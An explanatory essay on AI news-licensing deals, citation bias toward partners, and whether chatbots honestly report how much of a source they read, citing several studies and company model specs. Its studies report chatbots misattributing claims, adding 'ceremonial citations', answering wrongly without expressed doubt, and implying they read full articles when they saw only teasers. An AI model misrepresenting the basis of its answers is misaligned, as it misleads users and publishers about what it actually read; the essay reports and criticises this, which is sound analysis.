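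Coverage also varies by language and country. J.S. Held's *AI Content Licensing Deals for Textual Works* lists eleven deals that Amazon announced on a single day in February 2025, all with organisations that publish mainly in English. AI companies have since made deals in other markets, including OpenAI's with two Indian newspaper groups and the Brazilian newspaper Folha, and Microsoft's with Nine Entertainment in Australia. Folha signed as part of a settlement after suing OpenAI, so a publisher's ability to sue may also affect whether it gets paid. There appear to be no prominent deals for languages such as Belarusian or Uyghur, where state media supply an unusually large share of web text and independent reporting would add the most.

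Companies also tend to choose the same partners. AP has made deals with OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic, and it helped develop Microsoft's marketplace. CDP Institute's *OpenAI Licenses Associates Press Content for Training* describes AP's 2023 agreement, which gave OpenAI access to AP's archive, as a training licence. Hundreds of newspapers and websites already republish AP's reports, so an AP licence probably adds fewer new facts to a training dataset than a licence for the same number of local newspaper articles. An AP licence is more useful for giving a chatbot fast, reliable news, such as results on election night.

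### Do partners become more prominent in answers?

A deal could make an outlet appear more often in three ways. The system may be able to read the partner's whole article but only a competitor's teaser. The contract may require the system to credit the partner or link to it. Or the AI company may rank partners higher because it benefits when users choose them. Kelly illustrates this last incentive with Yelp's deal with OpenAI, which lets ChatGPT show people looking for a plumber a button to request a quote through Yelp.

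No one appears to have published a measurement of the overall effect. A researcher could ask a chatbot the same kinds of questions before and after a deal, then compare how much more often it cites the new partner with the change for a similar outlet that has no deal:

effect = (partner after − partner before) − (other outlet after − other outlet before)

If the partner's share of citations rose from 4% to 7% and the other outlet's rose from 4% to 5%, the estimated effect would be two percentage points. To test whether better access caused the difference, the researcher could give a chatbot the full articles from both outlets. If the chatbot then cited both equally often, access would be the likely explanation. If it still cited the partner more often, that would suggest that the contract or the company's ranking played a part. SPUR's records could supply the data for real users if publishers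 agreed to pool them.

How a company pays for licensed articles may influence which bias develops. If it pays per answer, each use of a licensed article costs money, so it saves by relying on free pages whenever they seem good enough. Under a blanket fee like Yahoo's, another use adds nothing to the immediate bill, so the company has no such reason to avoid members' articles. Neither method gives a company a financial reason to look for an unlicensed newspaper that has the only report of a problem.

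Giving partners more prominence can improve answers. Many reputable news sites block AI crawlers, and a licence can bring their reporting back into answers. A publisher can also supply clean text with a date and author, and send corrections that a scraped copy would miss. If a search on a disputed claim would otherwise find only propaganda, a licensed report is a clear improvement.

The risk is greater when reliable sources report different things. Suppose a national news agency with a licence covers the vote on the bridge in four paragraphs, while the county newspaper, which has no licence, explains the engineers' objections behind a server-side paywall. A chatbot that can access the agency's full report but only the newspaper's teaser will probably rely on the agency. Its answer may be accurate and credit the agency but still leave out the engineers' objections.

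## What honesty requires of a model that has read only part

A chatbot that can read only the first few lines of a newspaper article may still answer a question about it correctly. Whether or not the answer is right, the chatbot may leave the user with the false belief that it has read the whole article.

### Three separate failures

Suppose a user asks about the county newspaper's report on a bridge that will cost $48 million, and the chatbot has only the 80-word teaser. If it says the bridge will cost $84 million, it is wrong. If it presents the start date as certain, but its statements of that kind are right only 70% of the time, it is overconfident. If it says, "I read the report, and the bridge will cost $48 million," the cost is right and the confidence may be justified, but it has misrepresented the basis of its answer.

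Fixing one of these failures can leave the others in place. A perfectly calibrated chatbot could still claim to have read things it hasn't, because calibration tests usually measure confidence in facts about the world. Users also consider what an answer is based on when they decide whether to check it. Someone who thinks the chatbot has read the whole report has little reason to open it and look for the engineers' objections.

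Researchers have a standard that covers part of this. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on misattributed numbers in research written by AI agents, credits Rashkin and colleagues with defining when a statement is "attributable to an identified source". A statement meets this standard if the source supports it, wherever the system found it. "The bridge will cost $48 million" is attributable to the newspaper's report even if the chatbot never opened the report and took the figure from a radio station's website.

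### Four cases

| What the system read | What would be false | What would be misleading | What would be honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The teaser of the bridge report | "The report mentions no objections." | "Here is a summary of the report," followed by an accurate summary of its opening | "I could open only the first few lines, which cover the vote, the cost and the timetable." |
| A radio station's rewrite of the report | "The newspaper puts the cost at $48 million," after the newspaper has corrected that figure | The same sentence, when the newspaper's figure really is $48 million | "A radio station, citing the newspaper, puts the cost at $48 million." |
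| The abstract of the breast cancer trial | "The trial did not measure the time until treatment failed." | "The trial found no significant difference in its main outcome," with a link to the full paper | "The abstract reports no significant difference in the main outcome. I haven't seen the full results." |
| Only the free papers on a subject | "No study has found a risk." | "The literature finds no risk." | "The 15 papers I could open found no risk. I couldn't open 20 others that looked relevant." |

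The easiest mistake for a model that has read only a teaser is to assume that the source denies whatever the teaser leaves out. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, gives a similar example from the AI search tool Perplexity, which was asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Georgia's public broadcaster had not reported anything either way, but Perplexity, finding nothing about it on the broadcaster's website, answered that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute".

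When a chatbot reads a radio station's rewrite of a newspaper story but credits the newspaper, the problem is harder to catch because the sentence may be true. But the chatbot is guessing about a page it hasn't seen, and it will be wrong if the newspaper has corrected its figure and the radio station hasn't. Readers may then blame the newspaper. In BBC research that the EBU report cites, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary contained errors. There can also be more steps between the chatbot and the original source. In one answer, Gemini credited a claim about Musk to a Wikipedia page, which credited "some media outlets" and pointed to a paywalled Le Monde article.

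A research agent that has read only a paper's abstract has more reason to say "according to the abstract" than a researcher writing for colleagues, who can usually open the paper. People use a research agent so that they don't have to read the sources themselves, and they will reasonably assume that it has read what it cites. It is debatable whether citing a paper after reading only its abstract is misleading, since human researchers do it too and a citation doesn't strictly assert that anyone read the whole paper.

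A claim about "the literature" depends on how much of it the system reached. In the Spanish-plume test, where tools without controlled access each found at most 42 of the 102 articles, Gemini reported that 35 articles had passed its screening but named only 16, according to Al Kalbani and colleagues. A user couldn't check the other 19 or tell which articles were missing.

### What a model can know about its own reading

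A model answering from its weights usually can't produce the honest sentences in the table, because its training text rarely recorded where a document came from or whether it was complete. If the training data included the bridge teaser, two rewrites and the county's announcement, the model may give the cost correctly but be unable to identify which document it came from. Any claim that it had read the whole report, or only the opening, would then be a guess.

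A model can truthfully give only a general account of where its answer came from, such as "I'm answering from training and can't tell which articles this came from." A more detailed account would sound more open, but the model would have to invent the details.

The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why a model's own account of its sources is poor evidence. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) draws two nearly opposite problems from the newspaper's complaint. First, ChatGPT reproduced articles that the Times licenses only to paying customers. In one exchange, a user who couldn't get past the paywall asked for the first paragraph of an article about an avalanche, and the model supplied it. Second, a model can make up an answer and credit it to the newspaper. In both cases the user sees fluent text under the newspaper's name and can't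 tell whether the model memorized it or made it up.

If a model can repeat a long passage from late in an article, its training data almost certainly contained a copy of that passage, though perhaps as a quotation on another site. Failure to repeat the passage is only weak evidence that the data lacked it, because models don't memorize most of what they train on.

Some of the training methods described earlier attach a source to each document, but they weren't designed to let a model name its sources. Gao and colleagues didn't train their model to predict the website names. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' reliability tags affected what a model learned, but that doesn't show the model could report the tags later.

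A developer who wanted a model to name its sources could train it to do so directly:

1. Give each document an identifier and place it after the text, so that the model learns to predict the identifier from the content.
2. Train the model on questions whose correct answers include both a fact and the identifier of the document that stated it.
3. Test it on facts from documents that step 2 didn't use.

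The document identifier could include a note such as "opening lines only", which would give the model a chance to learn how much of an article it had seen. But no single identifier is correct for a fact that forty newspapers carry, and the model may store neither the fact nor the identifier if only one newspaper carries it. Even a correct identifier wouldn't prove that the model had learned the fact from that document.

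### What an agent can record

A system that retrieves pages is in a much better position because ordinary software can record what it received. For each page, a log could include the address, time, server response code, number of words received, and whether the page carried the publisher's label for subscriber-only text. The software could then mark each source as "full text", "abstract", "opening lines" or "blocked" without relying on the model. For the bridge report, it would record 80 words and a subscription prompt.

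The log records what the model received, but not what it used. Al Kalbani and colleagues summarise a study by van Dort and Heuss (2026), which found that a model answering from retrieved documents can add a citation without drawing the statement from the cited passage, or the reverse. A citation is therefore weak evidence that the statement came from the cited page.

Quotations are easier to check. When Al Kalbani and colleagues asked three tools for a supporting quotation and page number from each Spanish-plume article, a script could compare every answer with the original. All 100 of Codex's quotations and all 101 of Claude Code's appeared word for word in the right article. NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101. In a separate literature review, NotebookLM credited an article with a sentence that came from a referee's comment on the manuscript, not from the article itself. A reader would probably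 miss this error without searching for the exact words.

### How well AI tools credit their sources

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a February 2025 test by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. Researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, copied an excerpt from each article, and asked eight AI search tools for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which Google listed the original article in its first three results.

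The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, while Grok 3 got 94% wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 answers, so at least 119 of its wrong answers came without a warning. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited URLs that led to error pages. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones but also more wrong ones, mainly because they were less likely to decline to answer.

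Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of Texas Tribune articles for three of ten excerpts, even though the company had a partnership with the Tribune. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of an article from USA Today, which blocks its crawler. If the tool opened the copy, citing it is honest about where the answer came from but hides who did the reporting. Citing "a USA Today article, republished by Yahoo News" would identify both the copy and the original publisher.

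The Tow Center researchers asked chatbots to identify excerpts, which few people do, and ran each query only once. The EBU study used more ordinary questions. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 core questions, including "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers.

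They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Much of the sourcing figure comes from Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The other three averaged about 18%.

Many of these problems misrepresent the basis of a claim, though some are answers that gave no sources at all. An answer from Perplexity to the German broadcaster ARD attributed a description of Orbán's rule as "authoritarian and illiberal" to ARD's news programme, but the cited report didn't contain it. Finland's Yle called references of this kind "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched without supporting it.

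The figures may not match everyday use, because the broadcasters were judging the use of their own work and had asked the assistants to use it "where possible". The assistants had also been improving. Among the answers the BBC judged, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in its first study to 37%.

Later tests suggest that chatbots' answers about news have improved more than their citations. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports in six languages. On average the chatbots answered 88.1% correctly, and the best reached 95.6%. The multiple-choice format inflated these scores, since accuracy fell by about 16 points in a smaller comparison without answer options.

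Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 90.4% correctly without ever citing the BBC, and GPT-5 answered 85.0% correctly and cited it in 0.2% of its answers. Suzgun and colleagues gave full credit for facts found elsewhere, and they suggest that the lack of BBC citations partly reflects compliance with the BBC's rules against crawlers. It also means that chatbots routinely learn what the BBC reported from someone else's account, as in the radio station case. A chatbot can honestly cite that account, but it would be dishonest to add the BBC's name just because the story sounds like the BBC's.

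In 490 of the 1,497 errors (32.7%), the chatbot had found a relevant source that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language maritime reports put the share at 10–12%. A chatbot that answered with the higher figure gave the wrong answer but reported its source faithfully. An honest statement of its basis, such as "according to English-language maritime reports", would have let the user see why the figure didn't match.

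Research agents write long reports with many citations, so they have more opportunities to misattribute claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write such reports, then fetched each cited page to check whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right subject, and whether it supported the claim. Another model judged the last two, and people reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements to calibrate it.

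| Model | Link works | Right subject | Supports the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A user who clicks a link and glances at the page will nearly always be reassured, but the page often doesn't support the claim it is cited for. More searching made this worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

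Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, but they count a claim as a failure if the page doesn't mention it, so an unsupported claim may still be true. The method may also exaggerate how often agents misreport their sources. The software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that lack one. The judge of subject matter was given at most 5,000 characters of each page, and if the judge of support had the same limit, it would have missed facts further down.

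Teasers could also affect these scores. If a server returns only the opening lines of an article, the link works and the page is on topic, but a claim from the twentieth paragraph will look unsupported even if the agent read the full article elsewhere.

Other benchmarks barely measure what an answer is based on. *NewsBench* (2026), which uses expert standards to score AI answers about news, rates cited sources by type and by whether a state controls them. It leaves answers without citations out of this score and doesn't yet deduct points for invented sources. A chatbot could therefore score well by citing a good newspaper it hadn't read.

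A more direct test would give an agent either a full article or its teaser, without saying which, and ask about something the teaser leaves out. Researchers could count how often the agent given the teaser found the right answer in another source, reported that it had seen only the opening, made something up, or claimed that the article didn't mention the subject. Several current models guess on about half the questions they can't answer correctly, so the last two outcomes might be common.

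### What AI companies ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) paraphrases that value as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about".

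That wording covers all three failures. It requires the model to be truthful about what it knows, which rules out false claims about the bridge, and about its uncertainty, which rules out overconfidence. It also requires truthfulness about what the system does, including opening a page, so a chatbot that claims to have read the full report after receiving 80 words violates the standard even if everything it reports about the bridge is correct.

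Under Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how its Claude models should act and why, creating a false impression on purpose through technically true statements or selective framing is a form of deception. Claude is also meant to be calibrated and to volunteer relevant information by default. A system that has only the teaser could fall short of that default by writing "Here is a summary of the report", even if every sentence in the summary is accurate and the model didn't intend to mislead anyone.

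The two standards agree about outright false claims. It is harder to decide how much reading an ordinary citation implies, and general principles don't settle it. Examples could help, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they teach little about difficult cases. A useful example would be an accurate summary of an abstract, where the only possible fault is leading the user to think the model read the whole paper.

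Neither company can get an accurate account of pretraining just by asking a model to be honest, because the model doesn't have the information. Asking is enough to get an accurate account of retrieval if the product gives the model a record of what each server sent.

### When to disclose partial reading

One objection is that constant disclosure would make answers useless. Nearly every answer rests on incomplete reading, and if a chatbot attached a warning to each sentence, users would learn to skip the warnings, including the few that mattered. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes has the same weakness, because it applies equally to every answer and so doesn't help anyone decide which ones to check.

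A system arguably needs to mention partial reading only where the missing part could change the answer. If someone asks what the bridge will cost, the teaser gives the figure, and "$48 million, according to the county newspaper" is enough. If someone asks whether anyone objected, the answer depends on the 920 missing words, so it would be seriously misleading not to say that the system hasn't read them. A summary needs the same disclosure, because it implies that nothing important is missing.

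This rule requires a judgement about text the system hasn't seen, but the system can often tell from the question whether to disclose that it has read only part. It should do so when the question asks for a detail that the available text doesn't contain, or when it concerns the whole of something, such as whether all studies agree or whether a report includes any criticism. The type of document also helps, since an abstract is more likely to leave out a trial's secondary results than its main one.

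The rule will sometimes fail, because a correction at the foot of the article might change even the cost of the bridge, and the chatbot wouldn't know. For small risks like this, a short label beside the link, such as "opening lines only", is enough and takes almost no time to read. But a limitation that could reverse the answer belongs in the answer itself, since only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*.

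A model can leave out details that aren't relevant to a question, but it can't say anything false. For example, a chatbot that has seen only the teaser of a paywalled article doesn't have to mention this when someone asks about a cost given in the teaser. But it can't claim to have read the article, even if the rest is unlikely to change the figure.
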